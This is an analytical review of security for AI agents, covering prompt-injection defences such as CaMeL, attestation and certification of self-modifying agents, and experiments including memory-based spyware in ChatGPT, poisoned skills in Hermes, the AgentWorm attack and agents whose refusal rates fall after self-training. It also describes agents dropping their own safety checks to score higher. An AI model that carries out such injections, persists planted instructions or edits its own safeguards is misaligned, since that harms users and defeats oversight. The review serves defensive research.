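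### Flaws without a patch

Lai and Spring wanted flaws in AI products to go through the same reporting system as other software flaws. Normally, a researcher reports a bug privately, the vendor has an agreed time to fix it, and the details then become public with a CVE number. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, accept that this system works for bugs in the software libraries used to build models, but think it will fail for the models themselves.

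A weakness in a model may not belong to one product, because the same kind of attack works on almost every model. There may be hundreds of ways to construct the harmful input, so a report often describes one example without identifying the underlying fault. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce the attack if the company keeps the model secret. The cause could lie in the training data, the training code or weights taken from another company, and sometimes nobody can prove which. Researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw so that the company can fix it, but waiting doesn't serve that purpose if no fix exists.

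A company can still retrain its model, sign the new weights and distribute them like any other update, but it cannot point to the line of code it corrected or show that the flaw is gone for inputs nobody has tried. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to ordinary engineering fixes, others to changes in how it enforced its policies, and others to more training for its classifiers, the models that sort inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing effort to find and patch attacks on its browser agent, which is more like keeping a virus scanner up to date than repairing a faulty program.

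Bieringer and colleagues propose a reporting system closer to that practice. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, and developers could use these to strengthen their next models. Reports would focus on the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, since researchers already know that nearly all models have weaknesses.

### An interpreter around the model

The main technical reply is to accept that the model is unreliable and build the security guarantee into the software around it. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, ordinary deterministic software carries out every action. The design builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, only one of which sees untrusted text.

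In a small example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text "Meeting at 3pm".
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
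3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. The labels stay with the address as the program uses it.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy written as ordinary code examines the requested action and the labels on its data, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to send out the payroll file. Even if the message completely deceives the quarantined model, the program has no step that sends the file, and the model cannot add one. The attacker can still make the model return a false address for Bob, so that a stranger learns about the meeting. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that fixing the plan in advance protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data that passes through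 it.

The policy in the last step is meant to protect the data. It could refuse to send anything to an address that came from an untrusted message, but Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the agent would fail at its task. Someone has to decide which of these flows to allow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that people cannot set all the policies by hand and that the job needs a specially trained model. The rules would then be written by a component that, again, is right only some of the time.

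CaMeL also applies its policies to one action at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it starts. For instance, a security team could require that no possible path through the program disconnects a computer from the network without approval. The check sometimes rejects a safe program because it has to simplify loops, but it can catch a bad plan before the agent acts.

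### What the protection costs

The privileged model has to write its program before seeing any of the data, so it needs to be told in advance what format each tool's output will take. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added this information to the tool descriptions and then tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models plan better without seeing the data.

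The researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies, so planning ahead alone caused those losses. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the further losses from the policies. On simulated banking tasks without attacks, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

The benefit is harder to measure because recent models already resist most of the standard attacks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested four models against 105 attacks in a simulated Slack workspace, and all four resisted every attack even without policies. To simulate the worst case, the researchers then altered their system, ELBA, so that a model that read an injected instruction always received it as its task.

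Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the model read some data, act, and then read more. A checker must accept each program the model writes before it runs, and the model's permissions shrink once it has read untrusted data. Each figure in the table is out of 735 attacked tasks.

| Model | Successful attacks, no policies | Successful attacks, with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies |
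|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, including those on Opus 4.7, 42% of which had succeeded without the policies. They also reduced the number of completed tasks by a third to just under half. A company that expects attackers to fool its model only rarely may find that loss too great for everyday work. For payments or medical records, it may prefer a guarantee that holds even when the model has been fooled.

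That guarantee requires an interpreter that tracks data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when that change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, so a program that emails a stranger only when "rich" is true reveals that the balance is high. A retry loop outside the interpreter caused another leak, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

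More gaps appear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. The applicant database contained an attacker's hidden instruction. The coordinating agent didn't follow the instruction, but copied it along with the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers then made the agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. In a larger test, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

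These are familiar software errors, and people can fix them in the usual way. Garby and colleagues wrote a new interpreter and proved that untrusted or secret data cannot influence anything it shouldn't, apart from exceptions stated openly in the program. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Nobody can yet prove anything similar about what a language model will do with an email.

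### Labels that spread

A model's answer takes on the labels of everything the model has read, so better code doesn't stop labels from spreading. CaMeL slows the spread by giving the quarantined model only the data needed for each step. The problem is worse for agents with a long memory. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a system that labels each session as a whole, so one excerpt from an untrusted web page makes everything the agent remembers from that session untrusted. Labelling each memory separately makes more of them usable, but an attacker may write text that hides a memory's source, causing the memory to be labelled as more trustworthy than it is.

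In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation without language models to test whether dividing the work among several agents would limit the spread of sensitivity labels. Once a simulated agent received sensitive data, everything it did afterwards was labeled sensitive. The labels spread less when there were more agents and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. Letting agents communicate directly also helped, because a coordinator accumulates the labels on all the data it passes between them.

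Direct communication means more connections to watch. If *n* agents can all contact each other, the number of connections is:

n(n − 1) / 2

Five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190. Even the best arrangement blocked some actions that might have been harmless, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Security engineers call this declassification when it releases secret data and endorsement when it accepts untrusted data as trusted. Somebody has to decide when either is safe, and if a model makes that decision, the text it is evaluating might mislead it.

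### Does the interpreter vindicate ordinary security?

As a way of controlling what an agent does, CaMeL is largely ordinary computer security. It isolates an untrusted component, tracks where data came from and checks each action against a policy, all of which computer security has done for decades. But its design assumes that an attacker may fool the quarantined model at any time, and it does not try to secure the model itself. This is close to what the NCSC recommends, and David C cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. The two sides disagree less about how to build an agent than about whether to call the result ordinary computer security.

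A more serious limit appears when the user wants the agent to do what an outside document says. In 1,296 attacked runs, the agent that Garby and colleagues built on their proven interpreter failed only twice, both times on the same task. The user had told it to make a payment described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file as trusted because it could not have completed the task otherwise. When the researchers removed its ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer make legitimate payments of this kind either. The original tests of CaMeL had encountered the same case, and its designers excluded it from the threats they meant to stop.

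Labels can't separate the honest request from the false one, because both come from the same file. A digital signature could show that the supplier wrote the request, but not that the amount is right. Ordinary security has always left someone else to check the amount, usually an employee who knows the supplier and might notice an odd request. If the company gives that job to a model, its access controls can limit how much money a mistake will cost, but nobody can bound the model's error rate in judging whether a payment is correct.

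## The case that self-modification removes what security protocols rely on

A model that never changes may be hard to predict, but its owners can test it and later use its hash to confirm that they are still running the version they tested. Once an agent rewrites its own memory, tools, scaffold or weights, earlier tests may no longer apply. Lin and colleagues give the most sweeping version of this argument. They say self-modification breaks three assumptions behind existing defences: that a system stays the same between audits, that it cannot modify its own safety mechanisms, and that an attack ends with the session.

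The argument is easier to judge one protection at a time, because a change that defeats one may leave another intact. Suppose the office assistant writes itself a new tool for reading invoices.

### Attestation assumes that a known hash means known behaviour

Before the payroll server accepts a connection, it compares the hashes from the assistant's computer with its list. A match is useful because someone has examined a file with that hash, and an identical file should behave in much the same way, even though the hash itself doesn't show what the program does. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes the same check for agents. A trusted party would vouch that an agent's code is a known version with a known hash, which supports the claim that nobody has altered or replaced it since the audit. The proposal was an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets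 many of the internet's technical standards. It had no formal standing and expired in October 2026, but it clearly states the assumption behind the check.

If the attestation covers the tool folder, the hash stops matching when the assistant saves its invoice tool, and the payroll server refuses the connection even if the tool is harmless. If the attestation covers only the weights and the scaffold, the hash still matches, but the assistant can now do something that nobody has examined. Memory is harder to attest. It may change with every task, so including it in the hash would block the assistant constantly, but a note such as "the finance director has approved all payments to this supplier" can affect what the assistant does as much as new code.

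The conventional answer is to attest again after each change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers signal material changes to a model, such as further training, and that organisations renew an agent's attestation when the agent or its model changes. The payroll server would then have an accurate hash of the new version, but the hash would not show whether that version should be accepted. A software vendor's engineers test a patch before they sign it, but when the assistant changes itself, there may be no one to test and sign the new version. The recommendation also relies on someone to signal the change, and an assistant that can edit its scaffold may be able to edit the code that signals changes.

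Code signing has the same gap. If the company gave the assistant a key for signing its own tools, and a stranger's email led it to write a harmful tool, that tool would carry a valid signature.

Frequent re-attestation also makes it harder to keep a history. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, point out that an identity based on a hash of the weights or the program is lost at the first update. Each version then looks like a new agent, and nothing links its record to the mistakes of earlier versions. *Governable Individuals* (2026) makes the same criticism of systems that keep checking an agent's current state, arguing that "freshness of state is not continuity of identity".

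### Certificates and logins assume that the approved party is the one that acts

A login or a certificate establishes who is making a request, and the service then looks up what that party may do. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act for them on another service without giving it their password. Sharif argues that OAuth "authenticates the container", because it identifies the registered application and not the agent inside it that chooses the actions. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that the latest version, OAuth 2.1, confirms that an agent has the right permissions but does not stop an attacker from persuading it to misuse them. A service also cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same prompt can lead it to act differently each time.

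Sharif proposes giving each agent a signed "passport". The sample passport, for version 1.0.0 of a purchasing agent, lists two kinds of permitted action and is valid for three months. If the agent rewrote its tools in the second week, the passport would remain valid, with the same version number, until it expired or someone revoked it. Short expiry periods and revocation are standard remedies for outdated credentials, but revocation works only if somebody notices the change.

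Much of the present weakness is ordinary neglect. Sharif, who works for a security company that stands to benefit from such findings, surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks. Servers like these would be insecure even if the agents using them never changed.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if companies fixed such neglect. This is the "capability-identity gap", in which an agent's abilities change while its credentials stay valid. Suppose a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent then installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent can now do much more than the company approved, but existing identity systems still accept its certificate. Even a system that ties the certificate to the agent's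 program misses the change, because the program file is the same.

Zhou's remedy is to put the tools into the certificate. The issuer lists every tool with its version, its permissions and a hash of its code, and then computes a single hash from the whole list. Whenever the agent requests access, the service computes the hash again from the agent's current tools and requires that:

H(t) = H_cert

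H_cert is the hash in the certificate, and H(t) is the hash at the time of the request. The office assistant's invoice tool would change H(t), so the assistant would lose access until a responsible person or organisation approved the new list.

This closes much of the gap for tools, though some changes still go undetected. Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the hash, reasoning that memories affect which actions an agent chooses while tools determine which are possible. For a tool whose code is secret, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. An agent with a general tool for running code can also keep writing new programs without adding anything to the list. Zhou recognises this problem and recommends either restricting such tools or monitoring them as they run.

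Frequent approvals are also a burden. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking a computer less than a tenth of a millisecond. A person would need far longer to understand each change. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance and renewing certificates automatically, but this lets some changes through unexamined.

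A certificate can also name the model that an agent uses. Zhou would check this by replay, in which a checker runs the named model again on recorded inputs and compares the results with the agent's original answers. Suppose the agent has switched to another model, whose answers would fail the comparison on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below some small number *α*, a checker who sees *n* passes can rule out such a large *p*. With confidence 1 − *α*, the remaining error is therefore at most:

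p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With 59 passes and *α* = 0.05, the bound is about 5%. At 99% confidence, 100 passes give 4.5% and 500 give 0.9%.

The bound covers only the version that the checker replayed, on inputs like those in the sample. If the agent then retrains itself, the 59 passes no longer apply to the running model, and the checker has to start the count again. Replay also works poorly for models that rarely give the same answer twice. In Zhou's tests, repeated answers from Haiku 4.5 had a character match of 98.7%, compared with 16.9% for Kimi K2.5.

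Another approach is to rely less on the agent's identity. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend checking at every tool call whether the action falls within what a person delegated. This suits a changing agent better, because a forbidden payment stays forbidden whichever version requests it. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions an unsolved problem.

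### Certification assumes that the tested version is the deployed one

Certification lets people rely on tests they cannot run themselves. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, includes an example of a signed credential for an agent's test results. The credential records an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, and separate scores such as 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for operating a computer. The paper presents these scores as static attributes.

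A self-modifying agent's scores describe its state on the day of the test. Lin and colleagues write that a safety guarantee for the architecture Wₜ does not cover Wₜ₊ₖ, the architecture *k* changes later, which may be the one people use. They say this problem arises only when the approval mechanism is part of the system it controls. It does not arise for ordinary software if someone outside the software approves each update, because the examiner can test the new version first.

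Small changes may escape notice even if examiners keep looking. An audit that compares each version with the one before may find nothing alarming, while a comparison across ten versions shows that a safety check has disappeared. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in every generation. After 50 generations it retains:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The agent has lost about 40% of its original compliance. This figure comes from arithmetic rather than measurement, and real changes might cancel out or make the agent safer.

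Testers can catch slow drift by keeping the certified version and comparing every later version with it. This takes more testing as the agent learns to use new tools, because tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can email the payroll file to an outsider. Ten tools form 45 pairs and forty form 780, not counting longer sequences. Repeating the full set of tests after every change soon becomes impractical, so an examiner needs rules about which changes require a new approval.

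### Recovery assumes that a reset restores a clean state

Administrators can restart a compromised program or, in serious cases, erase the machine and reinstall everything from a clean copy. An agent without lasting memory is easy to recover because a planted instruction disappears when the session ends. But a self-modifying agent may have stored the instruction somewhere that survives a restart.

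Suppose the office assistant reads a false invoice that lists a new bank account for a supplier. The assistant saves the account number, writes a payment script that contains it, and later trains on records of the payments. Deleting the saved number leaves the script in place, and deleting both still leaves whatever the model learned from the records.

Lin and colleagues say that people can reverse changes to text, but nobody can precisely undo a change to the weights. This is true of removing one lesson while keeping the rest, but a company that has saved a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly. To choose the right copy, the administrators have to work out when the harmful material first entered the system, and they lose everything useful that the assistant has learned since then. Malicious software that hides for months causes the same problem with ordinary backups, though it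 may contain code that a scanner can recognise, whereas the assistant's false fact is just an account number.

Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more broadly than its source intended. For example, an agent might record a manager's approval of one late payment as a note that late payments are acceptable, then turn that note into a rule in the scaffold. They note that security engineers would call many such cases privilege escalation, meaning that something gains powers nobody gave it. The ordinary remedy is to record where each item came from and separate permission to store it from permission to act on it.

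Proving that a recovery worked is harder than proving that an attack did, because one successful route is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a repair has to deal with every place where the harmful influence could become active again. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found much work on blocking attacks, but little evidence about repairing the later notes, tools and models derived from a harmful item, or about whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

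### Access control assumes that the controlled party cannot edit the controller

Anderson required a tamper-proof reference monitor because a program that can rewrite its own permissions has no effective limits. The same problem appears in an agent that can change its architecture. Lin and colleagues divide the architecture *W* into four parts:

Wₜ = (Gₜ, Πₜ, Ωₜ, Aₜ)

*G* is the sequence of steps the agent follows, Π the rules by which its parts communicate, Ω its goals and the limits on what it may change, and *A* the procedure that makes the changes. One round of change is:

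Wₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(Wₜ, φₜ, rₜ)

Here *r* is feedback on the agent's work, and φ is a score computed from it. The procedure *A* produces the next architecture, including the next version of *A*. Lin and colleagues call the result "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because the part that makes improvements can now also change itself. If the limits in Ω or any safety checks in *G* are ordinary parts of the architecture, the procedure can change them too.

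This can happen without an attacker, and even if the agent has no wish to escape control. Suppose the company scores the assistant by how many emails it handles in an hour. A check for suspicious requests takes a few seconds and sometimes stops an email altogether. When the assistant tries new versions of its scaffold, one without the check scores higher, so the procedure keeps it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which a population of coding agents edits its own scaffolds. Lin and colleagues see this risk there because the safety code is no better protected than any other code.

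The collapse does not affect every system that searches for improvements. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs that solve mathematical and computing problems, but its agents do not rewrite themselves. AFlow searches for better agent workflows, but the search runs outside the agents that will use them. The designers of these systems still control the outer loop, and Lin and colleagues accept that the problem is weaker there.

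Operating systems already protect a controller from the program it controls by keeping the controller in memory that the program cannot write to. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend placing critical safety limits outside the process of self-modification, which they compare to the way hardware protects memory.

### A grid of 25 places to attack

Lin and colleagues map the risks by combining five modules with five stages of change. Four of the modules match the parts of the agent's state: its model, its memory and prompts, its tools, and its architecture. The fifth is the group of agents it shares information with.

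| Stage | What happens | What could go wrong in the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | People set up the first version | They install a tool with too many permissions |
| Propose | The agent drafts possible changes | A planted email leads it to draft a harmful tool |
| Evaluate | The system scores the drafts | The score rewards speed, so a version without a safety check wins |
| Commit | The system saves the chosen change | The harmful tool joins the permanent library |
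| Serve | The changed agent works and collects feedback | The tool leaks files, and its results influence the next change |

Lin and colleagues rate 17 of the 25 combinations critical, meaning no effective defence exists. They rate seven high, because the available defences are insufficient, and one partly mitigated. In the paper's colour-coded chart, they use a five-level scale instead and rate every stage of architectural change "catastrophic".

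These grades are the researchers' judgements and do not measure how often attacks succeed. The grid also makes the situation look worse than it is, because the researchers' definition of a self-evolving agent excludes systems where a person approves every change, which is the most obvious defence. In their tests, an approval queue of this kind blocked every attack on OpenClaw, but the route Hermes used to change itself had no such queue. The grid is therefore more useful as a list of places to check than as evidence that 17 problems have no solution.

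### Ordinary software also changes

The main reply from those who see AI security as an ordinary computer security problem is that software has long changed while in use. A web browser installs its own updates and loads extensions written by third parties. When it opens a page, it may compile the page's code into machine instructions that nobody has reviewed and that aren't on any list of approved hashes.

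Engineers secure each of these by putting the important controls where the code cannot change them. Only the vendor can sign the browser's updates, so the browser cannot approve one of its own. An extension gets only certain permissions. The page's code runs in a restricted process, and the operating system limits which files and connections that process can use. As long as the code cannot rewrite these limits, nobody has to predict every instruction it will run.

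The comparison is closer for some of these changes than for others. A browser update comes from engineers who have tested it. A compiler only translates an existing program, so the machine instructions should do the same thing as the original code. When the office assistant writes a tool, however, it creates behaviour that no person has specified. The browser extension is the closest match, because the user may know little about how it works and relies on its permissions to limit the damage it can do. Ordinary practice is therefore more useful for limiting a self-modifying agent's actions than for predicting them.

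Qin and colleagues have worked out this reply in the most detail. In their design, the operator writes down the agent's purpose, its forbidden actions and the most authority it may ever have, and the system computes a hash of this document at every startup. The hash doesn't cover the agent's weights, memory or tools, so these can change without affecting it. A gate then checks the effect of every proposed action against the document. The agent may tighten its own limits, but only a change signed by the operator can loosen them.

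Attestation would then confirm that the assistant calling the payroll server is still under the same limits, but it would no longer identify which version is calling. The assistant's identity would also stay the same across updates, so its record could accumulate under one name.

Qin and colleagues prove that, over *n* checks by the gate, the chance that the agent exceeds its authority is bounded as follows:

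Pr(exceeds authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the chance that the gate misjudges the effect of an action. The second covers flaws that let an action bypass the gate, and the third covers a forged or substituted policy document. The formula does not depend on whether the agent has learned the right lessons. A badly mistaken agent may become useless, but it cannot give itself new powers unless one of these protections fails.

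### What the reply needs to be true

The proof assumes that the learned parts of the agent cannot write to the gate, the policy document or the store of operator signatures, even indirectly, such as by running a backup program that overwrites the policy. Keys need similar protection. Sharif's draft recommends special hardware for an agent's private keys in high-security systems, but allows less secure systems to keep them in the agent's memory. If an operator kept the key that approves wider limits there, a self-modifying agent might be able to approve its own requests.

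Every action must also pass through the gate, including actions by tools that did not exist when engineers designed the gate. The gate must judge effects correctly, which Qin and colleagues call the hard problem and say they have not solved. An agent can disguise an action by renaming a file or hiding a command inside a script. The gate also has to enforce rules on information flow, because an agent with permission both to read a secret and to send a message could leak the secret.

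Qin and colleagues tested several kinds of gate against 32 evasion attempts. A gate that looked for forbidden names and stated intentions let through 75%, while a gate that tracked what the program opened as it ran let through none. This is encouraging, but the test was small. By the formula used for replay, even if a gate blocked 32 randomly chosen attacks, its error rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence, and a real attacker would not choose at random. The agent may also get better at finding the gate's mistakes while the gate stays the same, so an error rate measured today may be too low for a later version of the agent.

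Even a perfect gate limits only the agent's authority. If the office assistant may pay suppliers up to a set amount, it can learn a false account number and send every payment there without exceeding its limit. Its old test scores would still be out of date, and the false number would stay in its memory until someone found it.

The operator also has to judge well when to loosen the limits. An assistant that keeps learning will sometimes have a legitimate reason to ask for more access, and the operator may not be able to distinguish that request from one prompted by an email an attacker planted. The operator can sign a change without understanding it, so the signature proves only that the operator approved it.

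## What experiments on self-modifying agents have found

In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that one piece of planted text could turn ChatGPT's Mac app into lasting spyware. The app saved an instruction from the text to ChatGPT's long-term memory. From then on, it sent whatever the user typed and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server, even in new conversations. Rehberger describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

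OpenAI had introduced the memory feature that February and extended it to free and most paid accounts at the start of September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In an earlier post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger had examined three ways to tamper with it, through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes one test in which he planted false memories in ChatGPT that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. TechSpot reports that OpenAI closed his first ticket because it considered this a "safety" issue and not a security one. OpenAI took the matter up after he built a working exploit that stole data.

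According to Futurism, OpenAI's fix closed the route the app used to send data out, but attackers could still plant false memories. The security company Radware later built a similar attack. In *ChatGPT’s memory feature supercharges prompt injection*, Nelson describes it as more persistent and more widespread because it combines memory with ChatGPT's links to other services.

The leak was an ordinary flaw with an ordinary patch, but the agent's memory made it persist. One demonstration cannot show how often this happens, or whether an agent that learns is less secure overall than one that does not.

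### Forty attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes

Lin and colleagues tested how well planted material survives in OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents that do similar jobs but learn differently. In Hermes, a background process reviews the agent's recent work every few turns and writes new skills, which are files of code the agent can run later. OpenClaw learns through an optional plug-in that stores lessons as data, and new capabilities wait in a queue until the user approves them.

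The researchers wrote 40 scenarios, ten for each of four kinds of harm: corrupting the agent's behaviour, leaking the system's secrets, exhausting its resources, and collecting users' personal data. They used GPT-5 as the model and ran each scenario three times. They tested every scenario on Hermes by two routes. In the first, a user installs a skill from a shared hub and a security scanner examines it. In the second, the background review writes the skill, and the scanner does not examine it by default.

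| Route | Scenarios that left a lasting change | Scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, skills written by the background review | 40 | 0 |
| Hermes, skills installed from the hub and scanned | 39 | 1 |
| OpenClaw | 0 | 40, all held for the user's approval |

In one scenario, text hidden in a document led Hermes to write what looked like a tool for checking logins but also sent the login details to an outside address. The scanner was off, but turning it on would have made little difference, since it missed the same skill on the hub route. It flagged three other skills in one run out of three, but those attacks still succeeded.

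OpenClaw's perfect score depends on counting a proposal held for approval as a blocked attack. No users took part in the experiment, so nobody knows how many of the 40 proposals they would have approved. A tool that claims to check logins might look useful to a busy person. It is valuable that OpenClaw asked first, but its security then depends on the user's answer.

Hermes's score is also limited, because an attack counted as successful once the harmful skill was saved. Other researchers have tested whether such skills cause harm later. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) opens a new session with no conversation history and checks whether a harmless-looking question triggers the stored skill. In one Hermes case from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), the background review wrote six files, five of them unsafe, although the agent had never asked to save anything. In a new session, the agent then used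 the unsafe skills in all three harmless tasks and leaked information each time while completing them.

Some of the 40 scenarios involve no attacker in the usual sense. In one, a user tells Hermes about stress at work, and the background review writes a skill that watches for signs of the user's emotional state. In another, a user asks for a skill that improves all the other skills, and the copies multiply until the system slows down. These are real design faults, but including them makes "attack success rate" a loose name for the figure.

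The paper is also inconsistent about how much larger Hermes's attack surface is. According to the abstract, Hermes exposes 3.5 times as many cells of the researchers' attack-surface grid as OpenClaw. The detailed comparison counts four cells for Hermes and two for OpenClaw, and the conclusion accordingly reports twice as many. A later summary counts seven and two, which gives the 3.5 figure. The conclusion also reports that the scanner blocked five of eight payloads, a figure that appears nowhere in the main results.

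Lin and colleagues say their comparison isolates the effect of how each system evolves. But OpenClaw differs from Hermes in several ways. It asks for approval, scans all new capabilities, removes sensitive details from its memories and stores lessons in a form that cannot run. The approval queue alone could explain the result. The researchers did not test Hermes with such a queue, or with its background review switched off.

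Results from a single model may not generalise either. *MerchantBench* (2026) had Hermes run a simulated online shop three times with each of eight models. Hermes wrote itself a skill in 17 of the 24 runs. It did so in all three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and in none with Claude Opus 4.8. A planted instruction is unlikely to survive as a skill if the agent doesn't write skills.

### A worm that agents pass on

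OpenClaw looks much less safe in a second experiment, which targeted its standing instructions. OpenClaw loads these from text files at the start of every session and can edit the files itself. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built a message that gets an agent to add the attacker's text to those files. The agent then acts on the text whenever it restarts, and passes it to other agents during normal conversation.

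The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network, with five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. A trial succeeded only if the text entered the instruction files, the agent carried out the harmful task after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Lin and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 64.5% of 1,800 trials, which is the same percentage as in the current results excluding Nvidia's Nemotron.

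Infection through the public marketplace for skills worked best, with a success rate of 82%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, allowing the attacker up to three attempts per trial raised the success rate from 54% to 78%. In 90 further trials, the agents never removed the text on their own, even after five restarts. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful task but spread the worm anyway, so a filter on harmful commands would not be enough to contain it.

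Zhang and colleagues also estimated how an infection might spread among 40,000 agents. If people cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round of contact, about 95% would remain infected even with the most resistant model. If people cleaned half of the infected agents each round, the share would settle between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. The estimate assumes that each agent meets five others per round and that all are equally exposed, which may not be true of real networks.

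Adapted versions of the worm infected Hermes at similar rates, but OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely. None of the public deployments the researchers examined had active controls that would break the chain of infection, which is largely a failure to use existing security.

The worm also does not require an agent that learns, only one with permission to write to its own instructions. No feedback directs the change to those instructions, so the change would not count as self-evolution under the definition of Lin and colleagues. As a remedy, an administrator can make the instruction files read-only. This has little drawback for an agent with fixed instructions, but an agent that improves by revising its instructions would lose part of its purpose.

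In the worm trials, OpenClaw edited its instruction files without asking anyone, but in the tests by Lin and colleagues it queued every change. The worm trials used a release from March 2026 and the other tests used one from June, so the software may have improved. Another possible explanation is that the queue covers new skills but not direct edits to the files.

### Safety can decline without an attacker

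An agent's lessons can also make it less safe even when nobody has tampered with them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows in a task). In most of their tests, they let an agent learn from harmless work and then checked whether it still refused harmful requests.

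The clearest measurements concern memory and workflow. In the memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and recorded its successful strategies. In the workflow experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise a coding agent's steps. The researchers tested both with 160 requests for malicious code, and afterwards tried adding a short safety reminder to the agent's prompts.

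| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After | After, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final workflow looked harmless. The model wrote three answers and then chose the best, but it tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a request to write malware was often the most harmful. An engineer could easily have designed the same workflow by hand, so the decline in safety comes from optimising for coding skill without testing safety. Automation does make such a mistake easier to miss.

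To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves. These included models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Absolute-Zero project and a 70-billion-parameter model from AgentGen. Safety scores fell for every model. When the researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training and tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps, its score declined gradually. SEAgent, which operates a computer, avoided phishing sites before its training but clicked on them afterwards. Extra safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

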